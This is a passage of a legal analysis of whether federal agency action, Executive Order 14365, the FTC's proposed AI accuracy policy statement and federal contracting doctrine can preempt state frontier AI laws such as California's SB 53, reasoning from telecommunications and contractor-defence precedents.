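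Kalshi could instead win on the words "exclusive jurisdiction". Congress could use similar wording to write a preemptive AI statute, but the ruling would not help a developer challenging SB 53 today. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch could join such an opinion without endorsing obstacle preemption, so Kalshi is more likely to win a majority this way than with Porter's argument about patchworks.

Developers would benefit most if the Court held that state rules can obstruct a general federal interest in uniform markets. They could cite that decision against the three states' differing deadlines and audit rules, but they would still have to find a statute in which Congress chose uniformity for AI.

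Kalshi has suggested that if the justices want to take a case now, they could decide whether the Act preempts state law and leave the meaning of "swap" for later. That would be the most informative choice for AI cases, because the Court could not resolve the dispute by deciding what counts as a bet.

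## Can a federal agency block state rules by choosing not to regulate?

A federal agency can sometimes block state rules by deciding that an industry should go unregulated, but normally only if Congress gave the agency power over that industry. Courts have developed this rule mainly in cases about telephone and internet service, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees. These cases now matter for AI because President Donald Trump has told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

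### Telephone rates in Louisiana

In the early 1980s the FCC let telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment faster. Faster write-offs increase the yearly costs a company may recover from its customers, which tends to raise rates. The FCC ordered state regulators to use its method when setting rates for calls within their states, arguing that slower write-offs would discourage investment and competition.

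The Supreme Court rejected that order by five votes to two in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC jurisdiction over charges for calls within a state. Justice William Brennan wrote that the agency couldn't give itself that power merely because it thought state rules would frustrate a federal policy. This decision is the main basis for the rule that an agency can preempt state law only within the power Congress gave it.

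In *Louisiana PSC*, the agency wanted to impose its own rule on the states, but in the internet cases it wanted no rule at all, which raised a harder question.

### The net neutrality cases

Under the Communications Act, the FCC can closely regulate the prices and practices of telecommunications services, which carry information unchanged between points the user chooses, as telephone service does. It has little direct power over information services, which let people generate, store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications.

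Internet access has features of both, and the FCC has reclassified it more than once. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules, which stopped providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. In 2018 it reclassified broadband as an information service and repealed most of those rules. It also barred states from adopting any rule it had repealed or any rule stricter than its own.

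Mozilla, several states and other groups challenged the 2018 order. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the new classification but struck down the bar on state rules by two votes to one. The FCC had relied on a federal policy of leaving information services unregulated. The majority answered that a policy doesn't give an agency authority, and that where the FCC can't regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

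The FCC also argued that nobody can separate internet traffic into interstate and intrastate parts, so a single state's rule would affect the whole network. The court replied that this mattered only if the FCC had its own regulatory power to protect. The same answer would apply to AI developers' complaint that they can't easily train a different model for each state.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, reasoning that when Congress let the FCC choose the lighter classification, it also let the agency protect that choice from the states. His objection has practical force, because federal deregulation does little for a provider if a state can bring the old rules back. The majority accepted that a particular state law might conflict with the 2018 order, but said courts should decide this one law at a time.

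California had already passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, restoring the repealed rules and adding a few more. ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable and internet companies, sued with other trade groups, arguing that the law undermined the FCC's decision to deregulate. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. It held that the FCC's decision couldn't preempt California's law because the FCC had given up its own power to impose such rules when it reclassified broadband.

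The trade groups also pointed out that the Communications Act forbids treating information services like telephone companies. The Ninth Circuit read this as a limit on the FCC, not on the states, much as the Supreme Court had read the E-Verify restriction in *Whiting*.

New York went further and regulated prices. A 2021 law requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic service for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. A trial judge blocked the law, but the Second Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024). The court reasoned that an agency without power to regulate broadband prices couldn't stop New York from regulating them. In December 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

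By then the FCC had tried to take its power back by again classifying broadband as a telecommunications service in April 2024. Internet providers sued, and in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set the order aside, holding that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide such questions for themselves, so a future FCC probably can't reverse this result without help from Congress or the Supreme Court. The advocacy group Public Knowledge finds this ironic in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, because in escaping federal regulation the industry also lost the agency's protection against the states.

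The Ninth Circuit would hear any federal appeal over SB 53, and the Second Circuit would hear any over the RAISE Act. Federal trial judges in California and New York must follow their circuits' broadband decisions. A developer suing California would therefore have to explain why federal inaction on AI preempts SB 53 when a formal FCC order against regulating broadband didn't preempt the state's net neutrality law. The broadband providers could at least point to an agency that had once regulated them. An appeal over Illinois's act would go to the Seventh Circuit, which neither decision binds.

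### When deregulation can preempt

The Supreme Court said in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) that a federal decision not to regulate an area can preempt state law as fully as a decision to regulate, if it amounts to a judgment that nobody should regulate there. The Court found no such judgment in that case, because the federal power regulator had concluded only that it lacked jurisdiction over the rates that rural electricity cooperatives charged. Arkansas could therefore regulate those rates. The FCC's 2018 order similarly placed broadband largely outside the agency's own authority, although the FCC also said that it wanted states not to regulate it.

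In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court applied the same idea to a safety decision. Jeanne Sprietsma died after she fell from a motorboat and its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer, arguing that it should have fitted a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had the power to require guards but, after studying them, decided in 1990 not to. All nine justices still let the lawsuit go ahead. The Coast Guard had found that the evidence didn't justify a federal requirement, partly because no guard suited every kind of boat, but it had not decided that states and juries shouldn't impose their own requirements.

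Under *Sprietsma*, even an agency with undisputed authority can block state rules by not regulating only if it decides that the states shouldn't regulate either. A finding that the evidence doesn't yet support a federal rule is not enough. An AI regulator that declined to require safety plans because the science was immature would be in much the same position as the Coast Guard.

Deregulation preempted state law in *Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line v. State Oil and Gas Board* (1986). Congress had ended federal price controls on some natural gas so that the market could set the price. Mississippi then ordered pipeline companies to buy gas from every owner of a shared field, including owners with whom they had no contract. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law preempted Mississippi's order, even though the federal regulator could no longer control those purchases itself.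 But Congress itself had chosen a free market by statute, and no comparable statute covers AI.

The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018) is the precedent that would help AI developers most. Charter, a cable company, sold telephone service over internet connections, and Minnesota's utility regulator wanted to apply the state's telephone rules to it. By two votes to one, the court held that the service was an information service because it converted calls from one format to another. It then held that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of not regulating such services. The court said little about how that policy came to bind the states.

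Under a literal reading of *Charter*, federal law would preempt SB 53 if a frontier model counts as an information service. But it would also preempt most state rules for websites, search engines and phone apps, and nothing in the Communications Act suggests that Congress intended that. The decision binds only federal courts in the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, none of which has enacted a frontier AI law. *Charter*'s reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the later decisions on broadband.

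In 2019, the Supreme Court declined Minnesota's request to review *Charter*. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the case was a poor one to take but doubted that the Eighth Circuit was right. He questioned whether a federal policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", is law under the Supremacy Clause. In his view, the Eighth Circuit's approach lets the executive branch make law by declining to act. His opinion is not binding, but a developer relying on *Charter* has little hope of winning either justice's vote.

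### What the FCC has done about AI

The FCC first raised the question of state AI laws in September 2025, in two notices about building communications networks. In the notice on wireless networks, the agency asked the public for "legal theories" under which it could preempt state and local AI rules, according to the law firm HWG's newsletter, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). In the other, it asked whether such rules effectively prohibit telephone and other wired services. The request for theories suggests that the FCC had not settled on one of its own.

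Executive Order 14365, issued that December, directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a possible federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). The chairman must do so within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of burdensome state AI laws. The FCC may decide not to adopt a standard.

Chairman Brendan Carr announced on December 12 that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Five days later, he told a Senate committee that the agency was "open-minded" about where it would lead. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, told the same committee that the FCC's authority was "very dubious" because the Communications Act doesn't mention AI and Congress has created no federal framework for it. FedScoop covered the hearing in *Brendan Carr says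 FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025).

The promised proceeding does not appear to have started. In June 2026 the FCC turned its earlier inquiry about wired networks into a proposed rule, *Build America* (2026). The proposal would limit how long states and cities may take to process construction permits, what they may charge, what free work they may demand, and what extra conditions they may set when a network carries several services. None of its four main proposals concerns state AI laws, although the FCC had asked about them in the inquiry.

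Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year: the executive order, White House recommendations to Congress, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The list does not include an FCC proceeding.

### Do communications statutes reach AI developers?

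Carr mainly points to section 253 of the Communications Act, which does give the FCC power to preempt. He has described it as covering state laws that prohibit "modern infrastructure", but Public Knowledge points out that the text is narrower. It covers state requirements that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect.

A frontier model doesn't provide a telecommunications service, because it writes an answer to the user's question instead of delivering the user's own message unchanged. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia made this argument to the FCC in State of Arizona et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2025), whose signers included several Republican-led states, among them Utah and Tennessee. They added that the FCC had never defined AI, and that a power to preempt every law on AI use could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed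 a brief full of AI-invented cases. Nineteen states objected again in the wireless proceeding, in State of California et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2026).

The states have an interest in the outcome, but lawyers outside the dispute read the statute similarly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that AI seems to fit most naturally as an information service, which the FCC can't regulate, and that the FCC's legal basis for a preemptive disclosure standard is unclear.

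Public Knowledge goes further and doubts that AI is an information service. The statute defines such services as working "via telecommunications", and the Sixth Circuit has held that broadband is not a telecommunications service. This reading seems too strict, because the court said in the same opinion that everyone agrees websites and similar online businesses offer information services. The FCC lacks direct power over AI developers whether or not AI is an information service.

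Section 253 could still preempt some state AI laws. Telephone companies use AI to detect fraud, route calls and manage their networks. If a state banned all these uses, a company might show that it could no longer offer a competitive telephone service. But SB 53 regulates companies that train frontier models, not the telephone companies that use them. Even a company that did both could publish a safety framework without disrupting its telephone service. The Ninth Circuit has held that section 253 requires an actual or effective prohibition, so a possibility of harm to telephone service would not be enough.

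The FCC's June proposal makes a more ambitious argument. One cable and fibre network often carries both telephone calls and internet traffic. The FCC reasons that a state rule making broadband unprofitable, such as price regulation, could therefore stop a company from building the network and offering telephone service. The FCC proposed to presume unlawful only those permit delays and fees that exceed its limits, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) describes the proposal as making state regulation of broadband prices presumptively unlawful.

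A cable industry group wants the FCC to use the new rules to stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. If that worked, the FCC could override New York's $15 law by using a power that Congress gave it. Its earlier attempt to do so by giving up one of its powers failed. The same argument is much weaker for AI, because a developer would have to show that the cost of publishing safety plans reduces the use of AI so much that companies stop building telephone networks.

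The FCC may not be able to preempt whole categories of state law under section 253. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, notes that Congress told the agency to preempt enforcement of any "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" that it finds in violation. She reads this as allowing decisions about individual state laws, not blanket rules. The FCC's majority tentatively disagrees. Under Gomez's reading, the FCC could preempt SB 53 only after reviewing it individually, inviting public comment and finding that it prohibits telecommunications service. California could reply that section 253 exempts competitively neutral requirements necessary to protect public safety.

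The FCC also has ancillary authority, which lets it act on a related subject when it must do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it. Public Knowledge cites a D.C. Circuit decision that limits this authority. The FCC had required television makers to build in anti-copying technology, and the court held that the agency couldn't regulate what a device does before or after a transmission. A developer trains and tests a model before any customer sends it a message, so most of what the state AI laws cover would fall outside this authority.

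Section 257 may be a better source for a disclosure standard. It tells the FCC to look for barriers that keep small businesses out of telecommunications and information services. When the FCC deregulated broadband in 2018, it relied on section 257 to keep a rule requiring providers to publish how they manage their networks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that rule in *Mozilla*. The FCC could argue that AI models are information services too, and that small companies need reliable facts about the models they build on.

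The argument would stretch the statute a long way, since section 257 says nothing about dangerous capabilities or serious incidents. At most, it would give the FCC the power to require disclosure. In *Mozilla*, the court let the FCC keep its own disclosure rule but did not let it forbid stricter state rules. A federal disclosure rule for AI would therefore probably set a minimum that states could exceed.

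Suppose the FCC opened the proceeding and announced that AI developers should face no disclosure duties at all. This decision would go further than the Coast Guard's in *Sprietsma*, because it would declare that nobody should regulate. But the Coast Guard had power over boat engines, and the FCC has no comparable power over AI models. The FCC's announcement would therefore not preempt SB 53, just as its 2018 order did not preempt California's net neutrality law.

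## Can an executive order or agency guidance displace state law?

An executive order or agency guidance can't displace state law on its own. The president or agency needs power from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States broke a treaty by not telling arrested Mexican nationals that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen José Medellín's murder conviction because he had raised the treaty violation too late under state rules, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Bush had serious diplomatic reasons, but neither a statute nor the Constitution let him set aside state procedure.

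President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, faces the same limit (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump adopted a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and promised action against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws until such a framework exists. The order directs federal officials in how to use their existing powers, and they must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". It gives them no new powers and imposes no duties on states or AI developers.

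### What became of the order

| Instrument | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created by a memo of January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No clear sign of publication |
| Notice restricting broadband funding | March 11, 2026 | No clear sign of publication |
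| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not final |
| Communications regulator's proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not begun |
| Recommended legislation | None | Framework released on March 20 |

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on time, through a memo it pointed out to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with Trump's policy. It can sue, but inconsistency with a president's policy is not a legal ground for blocking a state law. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that "existing Federal regulations" preempt them. LawAI notes that the order also lets the department use any other legal theory. In April 2026 the department joined a suit against Colorado's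 AI law on equal protection grounds.

The Commerce Department's list had to include at least state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and state laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. State frontier AI laws would fit the second description better, but the objection to them would then be based on free speech, not preemption.

It is unclear whether the list was ever published. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws did not mention it, and the communications proceeding that depends on it does not seem to have started. In any case, the list could not invalidate a law. It would only give the task force possible targets and identify states that might lose money.

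States have continued to regulate AI while this question remains unsettled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

### Funding pressure

Trump also tried to discourage state AI laws by withholding federal funding. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme gives states money to extend high-speed internet, and it has billions of dollars left over from network construction. Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce list would lose access to the leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an unwelcome AI law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

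A funding condition lets a state choose whether to enforce its law, but preemption does not. Suppose California gave up its broadband money to keep enforcing SB 53. A large developer that published no safety framework would still face a penalty and could not use the funding notice as a defense. If California instead took the money and agreed not to enforce SB 53, the act would remain law, and the state could enforce it again when the grant ended. If federal law preempted SB 53, California could not enforce it even if it gave up the money.

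Congress has wide power to attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In 2012, the Court also stopped Congress from threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding.

The AI condition is also weak because Congress did not write it. The Commerce Department would have to show that the broadband statute lets it refuse money because of a state's AI policy. Trump told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and AI applications that need fast networks. That explanation would be hard to write for SB 53, since publishing a safety plan has no obvious effect on broadband construction.

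### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

The order's most direct attempt at preemption relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Trump told the agency's chairman to explain when that prohibition preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to release it for public comment (FTC, 2026). The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal in late November.

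The argument is that consumers expect AI systems to give the most accurate answers they can, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them. On this view, state laws can push companies into such steering, and Section 5 impliedly preempts a state law that requires deception because the two conflict.

### Do users expect accurate answers?

The FTC's evidence comes mostly from advertising. The agency says AI companies have represented, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible", and it quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also cites a finding that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.

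Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, tested this evidence against the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, which requires the agency to have outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, when an advertisement does not make an implied claim reasonably clear. Slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to promise anything about how a company trained its model. The figure on checking shows that people rely on AI, but they might rely on it while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC accepts that systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

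ICLE, a law and economics research centre, adds that the companies' terms of service warn of errors. OpenAI states that "accuracy will never reach 100%". This objection is weaker because the FTC is concerned with what a system is designed to do, not how often it fails. The FTC expressly excludes hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits. A warning about mistakes does not disclose that a company has chosen another goal over accuracy.

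The FTC could probably prove this premise against a company that had made specific promises, but proving it for the whole industry would require evidence about consumers that the agency has not produced.

### Does hidden steering deceive them?

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". If the company sold that model as a neutral source of facts, ordinary deception law could well apply. The company's motive would not matter, a principle Sayyed considers well settled.

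Deciding which hidden goals count is difficult. The FTC exempts both refusals to produce certain unlawful content and restrictions that protect cybersecurity, but an unexpected refusal also steers users away from what they wanted. Sayyed argues that the agency must treat both kinds of steering alike unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw".

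Many requests also have no single accurate answer. A request for marriage advice may have several sensible answers, and a court cannot easily measure how far any of them departs from the best one. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) also object that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model will say. The Supreme Court has not decided how far that protection extends to AI, but the objection gives judges another reason to confine Section 5 to false claims about products.

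### Does state law require deception?

The FTC's main example is Colorado, whose original law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The legislature replaced that law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC says in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC worries that a developer could be liable when a customer uses its system to discriminate, and might quietly distort the system's outputs to avoid that risk.

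The new Colorado law covers systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring and lending. It requires developers to supply documentation and businesses to notify the people affected. It also divides responsibility between developers and their customers in discrimination cases brought under existing state law. None of these provisions requires a company to give false answers or hide that it is doing so. The FTC is instead predicting that the law might tempt companies to deceive.

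The FTC also concedes that a company can pursue goals other than accuracy without deceiving users if it tells them clearly enough. The law firm Steptoe's commentary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, describes how a company could use this concession to obey both laws by adjusting its system to meet Colorado's requirements and displaying a prominent, persistent notice that the system puts compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations of accuracy.

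The impossibility argument fails because Section 5 penalises a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, and the company can remove the mismatch by changing what it says. A real conflict would arise only if a state ordered a company to slant its answers and also forbade it from telling users. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

The FTC has a slightly stronger argument under obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the agency might argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because companies would struggle to disclose the changes fully or consistently. Companies may indeed struggle, since the FTC has said little about what an adequate notice would contain. But the agency would then be relying on the vagueness of its own disclosure standard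 to defeat a state law, and a court could more easily tell it to clarify the standard than hold the law preempted.

### Does preemption follow?

Section 5 is a federal statute, so it would preempt a state law that actually required deception, even if the FTC had never issued a statement. The agency has difficulty extending that narrow point to a general theory about state AI laws.

The FTC admits that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause. For implied preemption, it cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. Congress had given a federal regulator comprehensive control over those companies' rates and facilities, including tools to examine their financing. Section 5, a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct, gives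 the FTC no comparable control over AI. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* points out that every state has its own consumer protection law and that the FTC often works with states to enforce them.

The document is also a policy statement, which is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), another law firm's commentary. Requesting public comment does not turn it into a regulation. *Wyeth* and *Albrecht* limit the weight such a document can carry in a preemption case.

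In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on internet freedom, and three years later it ordered Comcast to change how the company handled file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to any duty that Congress had given the agency, and the policy statement did not itself give the FCC authority to issue the order.

The FTC could have made the narrower point that obeying a state law is no defence if a company deceives its customers. Both Sayyed and ICLE would accept this. A company that distorted its model because of Colorado's law, without telling its customers, could then face a federal penalty while Colorado's law remained in force.

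### The comments

Civil rights and privacy groups opposed the FTC's preemption theory. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the statement. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by breaking state AI laws than by following them. It also accused the FTC of discouraging compliance by threatening companies that obey those laws.

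Objections from critics who dislike state regulation are more telling. ICLE agrees with the FTC that a single national policy may serve consumers better than a patchwork of state laws, but it thinks established preemption doctrine fits the FTC Act poorly. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had warned in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". It also reminded officials that the first Trump administration had promised not to use guidance in place of rulemaking.

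Support for the statement is more limited. Sayyed endorses its treatment of motive, hallucinations and fine print, and Arnold & Porter expects some companies to welcome a federal argument against state rules. The America First Policy Institute, which backs Trump's order, wants Congress to set national standards and to distinguish transparency protections from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", so even this supporter of the order does not chiefly target laws that mainly require disclosure.

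### Publication and incident reports

The FTC's theory hardly applies to the state frontier AI laws, which require truthful disclosures and don't regulate a model's answers. These disclosure duties support Section 5's purpose. Incident reports go to state officials, so they are unlikely to mislead consumers about a product.

A developer could try to extend the theory to its duty to follow its own framework. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that a model will refuse to help design a biological weapon. The safeguard changes the model's answers, and state law penalises a large developer for dropping it. But the developer chose the safeguard and published it, so it is not a hidden goal. If the FTC thought too few users would read a framework on a company website, the developer could add a notice to the product. The FTC's exemption for some safety refusals would probably cover much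 of this conduct anyway.

Section 5 may even give developers another reason to keep their promises. A company that advertised safeguards in its framework and secretly abandoned them would risk an ordinary deception case as well as a state penalty.

### Voluntary standards and the March framework

The federal government also offers AI developers technical guidance through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center works with companies to test advanced models and develops voluntary standards. Ignoring a voluntary standard breaks no federal law, so a state rule that requires something different does not force a developer to choose between two legal duties.

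Suppose the center recommended testing a model for biological risks once before release, and a state required two tests. A developer could comply with both by running two tests. If the center recommended no test, the state requirement would still stand, much as Arizona's E-Verify requirement did in *Whiting*.

A voluntary standard can become binding if Congress writes it into a statute, an agency with the necessary power adopts it as a regulation, or a company accepts it in a contract. A state can also adopt it, as SB 53 allows for incident reporting.

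The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, released on March 20, 2026, is even further from being law, because it only recommends legislation to Congress. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that it would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms. The framework cannot by itself create that remedy or remove a state's power to regulate. The FTC cites the framework in its proposed statement, but the citation does not give the statement legal force, since both documents are nonbinding.

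Trump's order reflects this limit. One section calls for an FTC policy statement, and the next calls for legislation that preempts state laws. The administration would have much less need for that legislation if the policy statement could preempt state laws itself.

### *Loper Bright* and agencies' views of their own powers

An agency might try to fill the gap by reading an old statute broadly. Until 2024 this had a good chance of success because, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute it administered. In 2013 the Supreme Court confirmed that this deference extended to an agency's interpretation of the scope of its own authority.

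The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not say that these companies had to pay for them, and the lower courts had deferred to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if it is careful and consistent, but an agency does not gain the power to decide just because a statute is unclear.

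This matters for preemption because a conflict depends on what federal law requires. Under *Wyeth*, judges already owed no deference to an agency's conclusion that state law is preempted. But before *Loper Bright*, an agency could still try to create a conflict by reading its statute broadly and asking judges to defer to that reading. Now a judge hearing a challenge to a state AI law would decide independently both what Section 5 prohibits and whether the state law conflicts with it.

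Under the decision, when Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, a judge must respect the agency's choice if it stays within the limits Congress set. Section 18 of the FTC Act gives the FTC such discretion by letting it issue rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive.

### What a binding regulation would need

The FTC would have to use Section 18 to make a deception rule with the force of law. This is slower than publishing a statement because the agency must give advance notice, have reason to believe that the practice is widespread, publish a proposed rule and offer an informal hearing. It would also need better evidence than it has offered so far. Sayyed points out that the FTC supports its claim about hidden training with a single news report of an employee's remarks.

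A properly made agency rule can displace state law. In the 1980s the FTC banned certain harsh debt collection terms, some of which state laws expressly allowed. Creditors sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the agency had limited the rule's preemptive effect to direct conflicts, as IAPP's *A view from DC* recounts. The ban was specific, so a court could compare it with state law clause by clause.

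An AI rule could follow that model by prohibiting companies from advertising accuracy while secretly training their systems to pursue something else, and it would have a fair chance of surviving in court. A national standard for the accuracy of AI answers would not have that chance, because Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF could argue under the major questions doctrine that Congress never clearly gave the FTC such broad power.

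Neither rule would preempt SB 53, because a developer could obey either one and still publish its framework and report incidents. To displace those duties, the FTC would have to prohibit the publication or the reports, then persuade a judge that telling the public the truth about a model's risks, or telling a state official about a serious incident, is an unfair or deceptive practice.

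## Could federal purchasing rules and contracts override state AI laws?

The federal government also buys AI, and it can set terms for its suppliers that it can't impose on the whole industry. A purchasing rule binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, so it can't override a state law for other companies. A contract can override a state duty for a supplier, but usually only if the government required the conduct that the state penalises.

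### *Boyle* and the helicopter hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, since water pressure holds an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract called for a hatch that opened outward.

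In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law can displace a state-law claim over a military contractor's defective design, even though no statute says so. Justice Antonin Scalia based his reasoning on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many injuries but not for its policy choices, such as how to design a military helicopter. He reasoned that if a jury could make the manufacturer pay for the government's choice, the manufacturer would raise its prices or refuse to build the design. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered giving contractors this protection but never enacted it.

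The Court limited the defence to cases where the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that the manufacturer knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that a federal official considered the disputed feature.

Scalia gave an example of a contract that would not override state law. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature. The contract doesn't require the feature or rule it out, so the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and the state law.

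### *Hencely* and the Bagram bombing

On Veterans Day in 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, walked towards the start of a five-kilometre race on the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped to question him, and Nayeb set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries, and the Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

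Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that ran services on the base. The military had told its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past with the Taliban. But it had also told Fluor to escort workers like him and keep them in constant view outside their work sites. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Fluor had let Nayeb borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to make the bomb, and nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he had stayed after his shift.

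Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are based. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case under a rule it called "battlefield preemption". The rule barred state-law claims over a contractor's part in wartime combat activities if the military kept command of those activities, even if the contractor hadn't followed orders. The judges drew the rule from another exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, one that protects the government from claims over combat.

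The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the combat exception doesn't cover contractors and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only for carrying out the government's decision. Hencely was suing Fluor for ignoring the government's instructions. The Fourth Circuit had itself accepted that a court could decide his claims without judging any military decision, so Thomas saw no federal decision that state law would interfere with.

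Fluor and the Trump administration also argued that the Constitution bars such suits because it gives the war powers to the federal government alone. Thomas answered with two early cases in which courts held American officers liable for seizing property during military operations. He added that Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it has for companies that carry out atomic weapons tests.

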